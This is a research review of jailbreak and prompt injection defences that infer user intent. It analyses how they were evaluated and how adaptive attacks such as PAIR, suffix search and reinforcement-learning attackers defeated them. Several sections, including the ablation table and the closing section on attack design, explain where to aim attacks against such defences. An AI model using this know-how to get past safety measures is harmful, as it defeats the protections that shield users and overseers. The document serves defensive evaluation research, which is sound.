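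The 99% agreement between GPT-3.5 and the annotators is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 reliably detects harmful replies. The annotators judged only about 3% of the defended replies harmful, so a judge that called every reply safe would have agreed with them about 97% of the time. The 1% disagreement could mean that GPT-3.5 missed a third of the harmful replies. A better check would have used a sample with more harmful replies and reported the share that GPT-3.5 missed.

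Another problem is that the human check's figures for undefended replies don't fit the main results. Zhang and colleagues also calculated agreement at a threshold so low that every reply counts as harmful, which makes agreement equal to the share of replies that the annotators judged harmful. That share was 89% for undefended replies, yet no undefended model in the main results had an ASR above 60% on DAN. Either the checked replies were harmful much more often than those in the main test, or one of the two sets of figures is wrong. Neither possibility casts much doubt on the size of the drop, but the human check supports the exact ASRs less strongly than its headline agreement suggests.

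### Four later defences

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 show how far practice has changed. In *Bidirectional Intention Inference Enhances LLMs’ Defense Against Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a model infers the user's intent from the request and decides whether to refuse. If the request passes, the model infers the intent again from the reply. *SafeBehavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also checks the request and the reply, but gives the reply a risk score between 0 and 1. It releases replies that score below 0.3, rejects those above 0.7 and rewrites the rest.

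The other two designs differ more from Intention Analysis. *InDe-LLM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate harmful intent from harmless context within the model's internal representation of the prompt. *DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the request in a structured form, reconstructs the request from the summary alone, and compares the result with the original. It treats the loss of important content as a sign of concealment. It also checks the original prompt for unsafe intent, and either check can block the request.

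| Defence | Attacks | Origin of the prompts | Tests that searched against the defended system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bidirectional Intention Inference (September 2025) | Eight single-turn and two multi-turn attacks, plus three multi-turn datasets | Two public templates and three existing datasets; for the optimised attacks, the system they were optimised on is unstated | No attack designed against the defence; unclear whether the search attacks ran on the defended system |
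| SafeBehavior (September 2025) | GCG, DeepInception, Papillon, IFSJ and PPPI | 150 goals from an existing benchmark and the datasets of two of the attacks; the system used for optimisation is unstated | Siege, a generic multi-turn search: ASR 14% |
| InDe-LLM (2026) | Ten attacks | Not given in the abstract | None mentioned in the abstract, which reports good results on "unseen attacks" |
| DoubtProbe (June 2026) | 3,672 prompts, including GCG, PAIR, DAN and CodeAttack | Published benchmarks and collections | Three generic searches: LLM-Fuzzer 4%, PAIR 10%, AutoDAN-GA 22% |

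The judges have improved. Tong et al. and Yin et al. both judge responses with GPT-4o instead of a list of phrases, and Yin et al. also use Claude 3.5 Sonnet to decide whether the system has refused a harmless request. The tests also cover more kinds of attack, most obviously conversations in which the attacker approaches the harmful request over several turns. On one set of such conversations written by people, Bidirectional Intention Inference reduced the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 57.93% to 1.39%.

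Reporting on how attacks were generated has improved less. Tong and colleagues' ten attacks include PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly revises a prompt based on the target's replies. The paper doesn't specify whether PAIR searched against the defended system, or searched against the undefended model and had its successful prompts replayed on the defended one. Under SafeBehavior's threat model, the attacker can write any prompt. But Zhao and colleagues don't specify whether attacks such as GCG searched with the defence in place, so a reader can't tell how much of that freedom the attacks used.

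Yin and colleagues describe their tests much more clearly. Their main tests use fixed prompts, even for attacks that normally search, and they report live searches separately. DoubtProbe's average ASR on the fixed prompts was 3.3%. In a live search, AutoDAN-GA, a version of AutoDAN, reached 22% on 100 harmful goals. PAIR allows a more direct comparison, with an ASR of 4.9% on the 82 published prompts and 10% in the live search. The samples are small enough that this difference could be chance, and the live test also used its own success threshold. The attacking model in the PAIR test was Vicuna-13B, which is old and fairly weak, so a stronger attacker might well have done better.

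SafeBehavior also did somewhat worse under search. Its attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 0% to 8% on the five main attacks and rose to 14% under Siege, which explores many possible conversations and builds on replies that partly comply. Intention Analysis failed on 82% of goals under the same search.

The three searches that Yin and colleagues call adaptive are generic by the stricter definition used here, because nobody changed the algorithms to suit DoubtProbe or designed them to target the structured summary and reconstruction that distinguish it from other defences.

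*InDe-LLM* makes a claim about "unseen attacks", which in machine learning normally means attacks that the developers did not use to build or tune the defence. Good results on these attacks are evidence against overfitting, where a defence learns to recognise a few familiar prompts and little else. They don't show how well the defence would withstand an attacker who has studied it.

### What a result on a fixed set supports

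Many people who try to jailbreak a chatbot copy an existing prompt. The DAN collection exists because online communities share such prompts, and developers have good reason to defend against them. If the prompts in a test resemble those that users actually send, a fixed set gives a reasonable estimate of how often this kind of attacker will succeed. Developers can also easily rerun the test after every update to check that a change hasn't brought back an old weakness.

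A bad result on a fixed set of prompts supports a stronger conclusion than a good result does. DoubtProbe let through 24.9% of the DAN prompts. Anyone can copy those prompts, so an attacker who knows the defence can do at least as well by sending them unchanged. A developer who sees a figure like this can fix the problem before running a more expensive test. A low figure shows only that these particular prompts rarely get through.

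Even that conclusion requires prompts that work on the undefended model. One group of jailbreaks in the DoubtProbe test had an ASR of 0% on Qwen2.5-72B with or without the defence. On Llama-3.1-70B, the same prompts worked 26% of the time without the defence and never with it, so only the Llama result shows the defence blocking attacks. Tong and colleagues found a subtler version of this problem when they checked which stage of their defence stopped each attack. Many prompts from PAIR and from Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, passed both checks but produced harmless replies anyway, so the defence contributed little to the low ASR in those cases. They suggest that the attacks had softened the request so much that the answer no longer served the original goal.

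The size and makeup of the sample also limit the claim. Intention Analysis stopped all 100 GCG prompts on Vicuna-7B, but every prompt contained the same string. If the 100 requests are a random sample of harmful requests, the true ASR for that string is probably below 3%, since a rate of 3% would produce at least one success in 100 tries about 95% of the time. The test gives little evidence about other strings that GCG could find, because it included only one, and the search that found it didn't have to get past the defence.

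## Does inferring the intent do the work?

An attack designed against Intention Analysis has to disable whichever part of the method protects the model. Most obviously, that could be the written statement of the user's intention, but it could also be the safety reminders in both calls or the full turn of conversation between the user's message and the answer. If the reminders provide most of the protection, an attack that only misleads the model about the intention will fail, and the tester may conclude that the defence is robust when the attack targeted the wrong part.

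### Taking the intention away

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the defence still works when the inferred intention is wrong. On a sample of 320 DAN prompts, they replaced a share of the intentions the model had inferred before the second call. One version used a placeholder such as "[secret]", and the other used random tokens from the model's vocabulary. Even with every intention replaced, the attack success rate stayed below 10%, far lower than with no defence.

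Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the two-turn format. Earlier research on in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from worked examples in the prompt, found that random labels in the examples did little harm as long as the layout stayed the same. The analogy is loose, because Intention Analysis supplies no worked examples and its single "label" describes the request the model is about to answer. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why the format would make answers safer.

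A simpler explanation is the safety wording. With the intention blanked out, the model still receives both safety instructions. The second comes right before the answer, a full turn after the jailbreak.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison with the self-reminder supports this explanation only for some models. On DeepSeek-67B, a plain reminder cut the average ASR from 60.0% to 5.4%, and Intention Analysis cut it to 3.7%, so the reminder alone achieved nearly all the reduction. On Vicuna-7B, the reminder cut the average only from 79.0% to 48.0%, while Intention Analysis cut it to 2.85%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inferring intent, because the two methods also differ in the number of reminders, their position and the number of turns.

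The one-pass variant has plenty of safety wording but no separate turn. Chen and colleagues found that the two-stage version did better than this variant against all six attacks on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B. Against PAIR on Llama, for example, the ASR was 5.0% with the two-stage version and 19.7% with the one-pass variant. Something in the second turn evidently helps, but it could be the written intention, the distance from the attack or the extra reminder.

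The masking experiment has two further problems. First, in all three of Zhang and colleagues' worked examples on Vicuna-7B, the first reply states the intention and then refuses. A model that has just refused will probably refuse again, and Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether they also masked these refusals. Second, DAN prompts usually contain the forbidden question in plain words, so the model can find it without a written intention.

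An experiment on image editing suggests how much the second problem could matter. In *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), researchers trained one model to explain why an edit was impossible and another on generic refusal statements. Overall, the first model refused 93.0% of impossible edits and the second refused 80.1%. On mazes, where the model had to work out from the picture whether the edit was possible, the rates were 96.0% and 41.3%. Blanking the intention might likewise weaken the defence much more on jailbreaks that really disguise the request.

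*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to cleanly separating the effect of the intention step from that of a safety reminder, because it tests them separately and together. Its intention prompt has no safety wording. The models accept images as well as text, and the benchmark moves the harmful keywords from the written request into the image.

| Harmful requests refused (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
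| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 6 | 10 |
| Intention only | 7 | 11 |
| Safety reminder only | 12 | 18 |
| Both | 36 | 27 |

Stating the intention on its own did almost nothing, but it made the reminder much more effective. If the two effects simply added up, the combined figures would be 13% and 19%. The judge looked for refusal phrases such as "I am sorry", which the reminder tells the model to use. This may inflate the figures in both rows that include the reminder, but it doesn't easily explain the difference between them.

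Describing the picture worked about as well as stating the intention. A caption plus the reminder led to refusal rates of 34% and 33%. Describing the picture and stating the intention can both turn the hidden keywords into text, so the benefit may come from making the harmful content explicit, whether or not the model works out what the user wants.

### Recognising a harmful aim and refusing it

Zhang and colleagues report that most of their models recognised the intention behind more than 90% of the SAP200 jailbreaks. They counted a success whenever the model's first reply began, as instructed, with "The essential intention of the query is". They add that the analysis was correct whenever the phrase appeared, but give no figures for this.

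The rule measures whether the model follows a formatting instruction. In an example from Yeo and colleagues, Qwen wrote the required phrase, described a request for hacking instructions as research for a novel, and then supplied the instructions. The rule would count this as successful recognition. It also makes the opposite error with Llama-2, which scored lower because it often refused immediately, without writing the phrase.

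Recognition doesn't guarantee refusal either. Among models with recognition rates near 100%, the share of harmful replies ranged from 0.3% for Vicuna-7B to 19.3% for MPT-30B. Zhang and colleagues plausibly attribute this to differences in the models' underlying safety, but given how they scored recognition, MPT-30B may also have described the intent behind requests less well.

Yeo and colleagues provide more direct evidence from models they fine-tuned on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, plus ten safe examples. In one published case, a model using Intention Analysis still identified the intention as harmful but answered anyway. The attack success rate on the fine-tuned Llama was 62% with Intention Analysis and 71% without it.

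*SafeDepth* (2026) reports a similar gap inside models. Harmful intent was detectable in a model's intermediate layers, but changes to later layers could still reverse the model's decision to refuse. An attacker may therefore be able to leave the analysis of intent intact and interfere with what the model does next.

### What the attention scores show

Zhang and colleagues also measured attention scores, which show how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it writes. For each part of the prompt, they took the highest score and averaged it over the DAN samples. In Vicuna-13B, Intention Analysis lowered attention to the jailbreak text in both calls and in all layers, while attention to the user's intent rose. They conclude that the method works by suppressing the model's tendency to follow the jailbreak.

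These scores show that the model processes the prompt differently with the defence in place, but not that this difference causes the refusals. Attention weights add up to 1, so adding almost any text leaves less for the rest, and a neutral passage of the same length might also lower the scores. Refusing could also be the cause of the lower scores, because the details of a role-play are of little use in writing a refusal. And a high score does not by itself mean that a passage had much effect on the output.

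A causal test would change the model's attention and check whether the answer changes. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) switched off attention heads, the components that compute attention scores, one at a time and measured the effect on refusals. It warns that even this test has limits, because other parts of a model can compensate for a missing head.

### Evidence that the content matters

The masking experiment gives some support to the idea that intentions matter, since the ASR generally fell as the share of correct intentions rose. The individual steps are hard to interpret because an ASR of 5% on 320 prompts has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points.

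Yeo and colleagues tested whether a good description of a prompt's intent helps a model that hasn't been trained to write one. They collected PAIR prompts that had already beaten undefended models, used Intent-FT models to describe the intent of each, and gave the undefended models both the prompt and the description. The attack success rate fell substantially on Llama and almost to zero on GPT-4.1-mini. Descriptions written by one model also helped other models. Chance variation between runs can't explain the drop, because every prompt had succeeded before and the models generated text deterministically.

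However, the experiment does not control for the extra text. Intent-FT's intentions contain no formal verdict, but the published examples include phrases such as "harmful" and "bypass content restrictions", which could act as a warning regardless of the request. Giving each prompt an intention written for a different harmful request would test this.

The intentions helped Qwen much less, which Yeo and colleagues attribute to its weaker safety training. Yet Qwen, like the other two models, had an ASR of 0% when the same harmful requests came without a jailbreak. If the jailbreaks had worked only by hiding the request, stating it should have restored most of those refusals. The jailbreaks must also have made the model more likely to comply in some other way, and a defence that only reveals the intention doesn't remove that effect.

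The evidence that finding the request matters is stronger for SENTINEL. Chen and colleagues replaced its token scores with random ones and tested Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B against GCG, AutoDAN and GPT-Fuzz. They measured how often a token from the original request scored higher than a token from the surrounding jailbreak. The rate was often close to 100% with SENTINEL's matching and about 50% with random scores, as chance would predict. With random scores, the models were less likely to refuse and SENTINEL often mistook jailbreaks for harmless prompts.

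Random selection also breaks the text into fragments, which may look harmless because they make little sense. Random passages of unbroken text would be a better control. A second comparison avoids this problem by scoring the whole text. The scores of jailbreaks then overlapped much more with those of harmless prompts, so selecting the request does seem to help. This is little evidence about Intention Analysis, because SENTINEL gives the model no safety reminders that could explain the result.

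In reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, wording can matter as well as content. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated several reasoning texts for each of 1,946 prompts and several answers from each text. Once they fixed the reasoning text, the answers varied much less, so that text affects whether the model refuses.

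But texts with nearly the same meaning could have opposite effects. Given one request about identity theft, a small DeepSeek model almost always complied if its reasoning began with the question of how someone might commit the crime, but always refused if it began with a statement that someone was asking how to do so. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose this request from a group of prompts for which the reasoning made an unusually large difference, so the effect is probably weaker outside that group. Still, the set phrase in Intention Analysis may help partly because it makes the model describe somebody else's request.

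### Which ablations to run first

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a defence to see how much that part contributes. Three ablations would help a tester decide where to aim an adaptive attack on Intention Analysis:

| Replace the first reply or the instructions with | If the ASR stays low | If the ASR rises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A blank intention | These prompts don't require a written intention. Aim at the safety instructions and the second call. | The written intention provides protection. Aim at the first call. |
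| A fluent but wrong intention that sounds harmless | The second call judges the request for itself. Misleading the first call won't be enough. | The second call trusts the stated intention. Aim to mislead the first call. |
| A plain safety reminder of equal length, in the same positions | The defence works much like a reminder. Start with attacks that beat reminders. | Asking about intent adds protection. The attack must deal with that step too. |

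The blank version should remove the whole first reply, including any refusal. The wrong intention should be believable, because random tokens don't resemble the mistake an attacker would try to cause. A model can ignore gibberish and rely on the user's message, but it may accept a plausible claim that the user's purpose is harmless.

The reminder needs to match the original in length because any change of that size may affect refusals. *SafeEvo* (2026) shows the same problem inside a model. Disabling the units identified as responsible for refusals in Llama-3-8B cut the refusal rate from 55% to 0%, but disabling an equal number of random units also cut it, to 38%. This control showed that part of the drop was not specific to the chosen units.

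Each version should also be tested on harmless requests. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a small Qwen model refused 83.6% of harmless test prompts after it was trained to refuse following a fixed text with no real reasoning. Long and colleagues found that safety reminders tend to raise refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, while steps such as stating the intention improve the model's ability to tell them apart. A reminder could therefore match Intention Analysis on ASR but be a worse defence because it makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

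Running the full defence and the three ablations on 320 prompts takes at most 2,560 model calls, about 1% of the queries Nasr and colleagues count for a single GCG string. The prompts should include some that disguise the request well, because testing on DAN alone could make inferring the intent look unnecessary.

The results can also show how many parts of a defence an attack has to disable. In Long and colleagues' experiment, removing either the intention or the reminder eliminated most of the protection, so an attacker would need to disable only the easier one. On DAN, Intention Analysis kept most of its protection without a meaningful intention. If the full defence also keeps most of its protection without its safety wording, either part can protect the model without the other, and an attack has to disable both.

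## What happens when the attacker searches against the defence?

In its original tests, Intention Analysis kept the average attack success rate at or below 8.34% on every model. Yeo and colleagues later ran two iterative attacks against it on three newer models, and the success rate ranged from 17% to 92%.

### Intention Analysis and Intent-FT under iterative attack

The goals were the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. One attack was PAIR, which Yeo and colleagues ran as 15 parallel attempts of up to three rounds each, or at most 45 tries per goal. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the attacking model because it found more successful attacks than the model used in the original PAIR.

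The other attack, from a paper by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, places the request in a handwritten template, adds a short string of tokens, and then searches for a better string. Yeo and colleagues allowed 200 steps and five restarts, or up to 1,000 steps per goal. This attack appears in the table as "suffix search". The table also includes DeepInception, which uses one fixed template and doesn't search.

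GPT-4.1 scored each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

| Model | Attack | No added defence, ASR (%) | Self-reminder | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepInception (fixed) | 49 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| | PAIR | 88 | 48 | 32 | 19 |
| | Suffix search | 90 | 82 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | DeepInception (fixed) | 63 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
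| | PAIR | 99 | 97 | 89 | 22 |
| | Suffix search | 99 | 96 | 92 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | DeepInception (fixed) | 86 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | PAIR | 98 | 74 | 60 | 40 |
| | Suffix search | 63 | 36 | 48 | 0 |

Intention Analysis stopped every DeepInception prompt on all three models, as it had on Vicuna-7B in the original tests. With the same models, goals and judge, it failed on up to 92% of goals when the attack could search. The search attacks' general strength can't fully explain this difference. On GPT-4.1-mini without a defence, DeepInception worked more often than the suffix search (86% of goals against 63%). With Intention Analysis, DeepInception's success rate fell to 0% and the suffix search's fell to 48%.

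The protection also depends heavily on the model. Intention Analysis cut PAIR's ASR by almost two thirds on Llama but only from 99% to 89% on Qwen. Bayoumi and colleagues found a similar gap between the same two model families for simpler prompting defences, so Qwen's weakness isn't specific to the intention step. Against the suffix search, the two defences were nearly equally bad on Qwen, but Intention Analysis did much better than the self-reminder on Llama, which suggests it does more there than remind the model to be safe.

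Yeo and colleagues used the one-pass variant on GPT-4.1-mini to save money. Chen and colleagues had found it weaker than the two-stage version on both of their models, so the 60% and 48% figures may overstate how often the two-stage version would fail on GPT-4.1-mini. Each ASR in the table is also based on only 100 goals, which gives it a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points.

Counting only a perfect 10 as a success makes these ASRs conservative, and a looser rule would probably widen Intent-FT's lead over Intention Analysis. Under PAIR on Llama, the mean harmfulness score was 7.0 with Intention Analysis and 3.8 with Intent-FT. If those means cover all 100 goals, the goals that didn't count as successes still averaged about 5.6 with Intention Analysis and about 2.3 with Intent-FT.

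Intent-FT did better than Intention Analysis in all six search tests. Yeo and colleagues developed Intent-FT and tested Intention Analysis as a rival, so an independent replication would be useful. But on Qwen, PAIR succeeded on 22% of goals against Intent-FT and 89% against Intention Analysis, a gap too large for minor differences in settings to explain. The suffix search still succeeded on 49% of goals against Intent-FT on Qwen, and PAIR succeeded on 40% against it on GPT-4.1-mini.

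### Did the attacks know about the intent stage?

The attacks searched with the defences in place. Yeo and colleagues plot the attack success rate against the number of iterations with each defence applied, and most of the rival defences failed within PAIR's first round of 15 tries. This is a different kind of test from the original GCG one, which replayed a string optimised on undefended models.

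Zhang and colleagues' description of the attacks doesn't suggest that they were given any information about the intent stage. PAIR's attacking model received the target's previous reply, that reply's harmfulness score, and a note on what the last revision had tried to improve. The replies could have revealed something about the defence, especially if they included the stated intention, but the model had no description of the two calls or their instructions. PAIR was therefore a generic search by the definition used here, and the attack success rates for Intention Analysis are lower bounds on what an attacker who had read the paper could achieve with the same budget and enough skill.

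The suffix search needed one change for Intent-FT. It normally chooses its edits by checking how likely the model is to begin its reply with a particular word, which doesn't work on a model that begins every reply with a statement of intent. Yeo and colleagues made it look for refusal phrases in the reply instead. This gave the search much less information, because an edit that makes refusal slightly less likely changes a probability but usually leaves a refusal phrase in the reply. Some of Intent-FT's advantage in those three rows may therefore come from a weaker search.

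On Llama and GPT-4.1-mini, the suffix search began with a string that had already worked for most requests, while on Qwen it began with a row of exclamation marks. The search still beat Intention Analysis on 92% of goals on Qwen, so a head start doesn't explain the defence's poor result there.

### Why the old and new figures can't be subtracted

The difference of 86 percentage points between the 2.85% average from Vicuna-7B and the 89% from Qwen under PAIR doesn't measure the effect of search alone, because almost everything else changed between the two tests. None of the three new models was among the original eight, and the harmful goals were different. The original judge was mostly a list of phrases, while the new one required a perfect score.

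The two papers also count successes differently. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* distinguishes an ASR that averages over all attempts from one that counts an attack on a goal as successful if any attempt works. Zhang and colleagues sent each prompt once, so their figures are the share of prompts that succeeded. Yeo and colleagues' PAIR figures are the share of goals on which at least one of up to 45 tries worked. Allowing more tries raises the PAIR figures, while the strict scoring rule lowers them, and nobody has measured the size of either effect here.

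Even two tests of the same named attack can give very different results. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues compared Intention Analysis with SENTINEL on two models and found that SENTINEL did better against four of the six attacks. For the two-stage version of Intention Analysis, they reported an ASR of 9.7% under PAIR on Qwen-2.5-14B. Yeo and colleagues reported 89% on the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger model may well be safer, but the goals and judges also differed. Chen and colleagues describe their data as 300 test cases per attack, which sounds more like one finished prompt per goal than a live search of up to 45 tries.

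A better way to isolate the effect of searching would be to run PAIR against an undefended model, replay the successful prompts once against Intention Analysis, and then run PAIR again with the defence in place. Yeo and colleagues already had the successful prompts for the replay. The model, goals, judge and attack would stay the same throughout.

*Exploring the Vulnerability of the Content Moderation Guardrail in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents an iterative attack built around how models infer intent, and reports ASRs of 86.75% to 97.12% on GPT-4o with defences based on intention analysis. This attack is closer to an adaptive one than PAIR is, and its success suggests that the poor results on Qwen were not just a problem with one small model.

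### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The broadest evidence on what determined attackers can do comes from a study of twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues released in October 2025 and later published at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. Only two of the defences mainly target jailbreaks. The other ten target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes for somebody else, such as a calendar entry or a web page.

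Three of the twelve defences add or rearrange text in the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four use a separate detector to flag suspicious text, and two rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel, one of the last two, gives a model a secret word to repeat and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign that the input contains hidden instructions.

All of the attacks follow the same four-step loop:

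1. Propose one or more candidate prompts.
2. Score each candidate by running it on the defended system.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the prompts, or the method that produces them, and start again.

The four kinds of attacker carry out these steps differently. Nasr and colleagues used GCG as the gradient attacker, but on only one defence, because they consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable.

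The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model whose weights change as it learns which prompts score well. It had 32 sessions of five tries for each goal. It received the methods section of the paper describing the defence, which makes it the informed attacker that Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

The search attacker keeps a pool of earlier prompts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new versions of them. Another model rates each result from 1 to 10, because a verdict of success or failure wouldn't show which failed attempts came closer to working. The search attacker could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The human attackers took part in an online competition.

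The original papers for most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero. RPO, which adds optimised text to the prompt to prevent harmful answers, failed on 98% of HarmBench goals under reinforcement learning and 96% under the gradient attack. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model so that its internal states become useless when it starts to produce harmful content, failed on every goal. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% on a fixed set of attacks to 96% under search. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely fooled the scoring system.

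The attack on Data Sentinel shows why the budget matters. At first the attacker made almost no progress because the defence rejected its simple prompts, and a tester who stopped then would have concluded that the defence was robust. Midway through training, the attacker found a few prompts that partly worked, and it then improved quickly until it could redirect the model about as well as if there had been no defence.

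### The more resistant cases

The search attack did less well against some combinations of model and defence. The table compares attack success rates (ASRs) for a fixed attack template and for search, using prompt injection scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. PIGuard is a small detector trained to recognise injected instructions.

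| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed / search (%) | Llama-3.3-70B, fixed / search (%) | MetaSecAlign-70B, fixed / search (%) | GPT-5 Mini, fixed / search (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 / 100 | 35 / 100 | 5 / 96 | 0 / 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 / 99 | 28 / 99 | 1 / 99 | 0 / 47 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 / 95 | 25 / 100 | 4 / 99 | 0 / 69 |
| PIGuard | 0 / 71 | 1 / 61 | 0 / 64 | 0 / 49 |

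The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so the zeros there are not evidence that the defences work. The 1% for spotlighting is also weak evidence, because the model tested resisted 95% of the fixed attacks without it.

PIGuard resisted attacks best overall, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether it would resist attacks as well if developers tuned it to raise fewer false alarms.

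Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching added little to the attacker's work. The median successful search on Gemini took 13 queries without a defence and 14 with either one. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. This fits three of the models well, but the drop from 75% to 47% for spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini looks like an exception. With about 80 scenarios, the drop is too large to be sampling error alone, but it could still reflect luck in the search, which varied a lot between runs and was run only once per scenario.

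They also expect that a larger budget would raise the ASR on GPT-5 Mini, for instance by running several searches in parallel. That seems likely, though they didn't test it. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so letting one search run longer might not help much.

### The human competition

More than 500 people took part in the competition, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote a text, watched the agent react, and could revise the text and try again. They beat every challenge without knowing which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

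Nasr and colleagues could compare people directly with the search attack on 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them with its 800 queries.

This comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counts as broken if any one of up to several hundred people breaks it, while the search had only one run. The results are closer when the search is compared with individuals. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The competition therefore shows that a large group of motivated people finds weaknesses that one automated search misses, but not that a typical person attacks better than the search.

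The share of submissions that succeeded gives a very different impression from the share of scenarios broken. Fewer than 1% of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% worked with spotlighting and 28.8% without it. The prizes rewarded short prompts, so people who had found a working prompt had good reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it, which raised the success rate. Spotlighting therefore probably didn't make Gemini weaker. The share of scenarios broken is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a defence can be broken.

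### How far the result carries over to intent-reasoning defences

None of the twelve defences analyses the user's intent, so the study doesn't directly show that Intention Analysis or its successors would fail. The study's relevance to each method depends on how closely that method resembles the defences that did fail.

Intention Analysis most resembles the prompting defences. Like them, it surrounds the attacker's text with fixed instructions and leaves the decision to the same model. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that beat models with prompting defences and those that beat the same models without them. If the same were true of Intention Analysis, it should barely have slowed PAIR down. That is roughly what happened on Qwen, but on Llama, Intention Analysis stopped most of the attacks. The written intention may account for the difference,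 or Llama may respond better to safety instructions. An attack designed around the intent stage might remove much of the protection seen on Llama, but nobody has published that test.

Intent-FT is closer to the defences that train a model on known attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that such training doesn't generalise unless new attacks are generated against the model during training, as researchers learned earlier with image classifiers. Intent-FT uses 100 existing jailbreaks and generates no new attacks during training. It trains the model to explain a request rather than just to refuse, which might generalise better, and its results against PAIR are encouraging. But a generic search reached an ASR of 49% on Qwen, so there is little reason to expect Intent-FT to withstand a search by an attacker who knows the defence.

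*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler, working independently, also reached an ASR of 100% against the trained defence Circuit Breakers, on both of the models its developers had released. They needed only three changes to an attack the developers had tried in their own evaluation. Their attack alters the numbers that represent the input inside the model, which an ordinary chatbot user couldn't do, whereas the reinforcement-learning attack used normal text.

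The comparison is weaker for designs that read the model's reply. The detectors among the twelve were mostly small classifiers that looked for suspicious instructions, and many successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful. In a typical scenario, the attacker wanted an agent to send an email, which looks the same whether or not the user asked for it. A successful jailbreak has to produce harmful content, which gives SENTINEL or prompt–response verification something to detect.

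Chen and colleagues ran a white-box attack designed against SENTINEL on Vicuna-7B, and its success rate stayed between 3.0% and 6.7%. When the attack hid the request from SENTINEL's matching step, the replies tended to drift off topic or turn into gibberish. This is the best published evidence that an intent-reasoning defence can withstand an attacker who knows about it, but SENTINEL's developers ran the attack themselves and tried it on only one old model.

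*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also points to an advantage for checks on the output. It ran automated attackers for up to 500 rounds to try to make models disclose protected information. The strongest defences that relied on the model itself held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely, so they would have passed a 200-round test. Output filtering leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

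Harmful content is probably much harder to filter than a leak because it can take so many forms. Checking the reply for harm helps, but many attacks still succeed. Yeo and colleagues found that PAIR still succeeded on more than half of the goals when they screened for harm with Llama Guard 3 or OpenAI's moderation system. Bayoumi and colleagues tested a layered defence in which the model reviews its own reply, and attacks still succeeded on 45% of goals on Qwen.

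*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result for IntentGuard, a defence with a similar name. IntentGuard makes a reasoning model list the instructions it intends to follow, then traces each one to its source. If an instruction came from untrusted material, the system alerts the user or removes the passage and runs the model again. The threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence and the model's weights. In one set of web tasks, IntentGuard cut PAIR's attack success rate from 100% to 8.5% on Qwen3-32B and from 72.6% to 10.9% on gpt-oss-20B.

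However, IntentGuard infers the model's intent rather than the user's, and it can use information that a jailbreak defence doesn't have. The developer labels text as trusted or untrusted, so IntentGuard only has to find out where an instruction came from, not whether it is harmful. In a jailbreak, harmful and honest requests both come from the user, so tracing the source can't separate them.

Nasr and colleagues also left out one class of prompt injection defence that they expected to hold. These defences, such as CaMeL, fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material, so injected text can't change the plan and most of the chosen attacks would have failed automatically. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing CaMeL and other controls that sit outside the model against an attacker who knows the policy.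 Like IntentGuard, these controls benefit from a separation between the user's request and text from anyone else, but a jailbreak defence that reasons about intent has to judge it from text the attacker wrote, or from a reply to that text.

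## How should an attack be designed to test a defence that reads intent?

To beat a defence that reads intent, a single prompt must get past the analysis of intent, produce an answer that gives the attacker the harmful help they wanted, and get that answer past any check on the output. A tester who works on only one of these requirements can easily get a low ASR that reflects the design of the attack more than the strength of the defence.

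### Several conditions, one prompt

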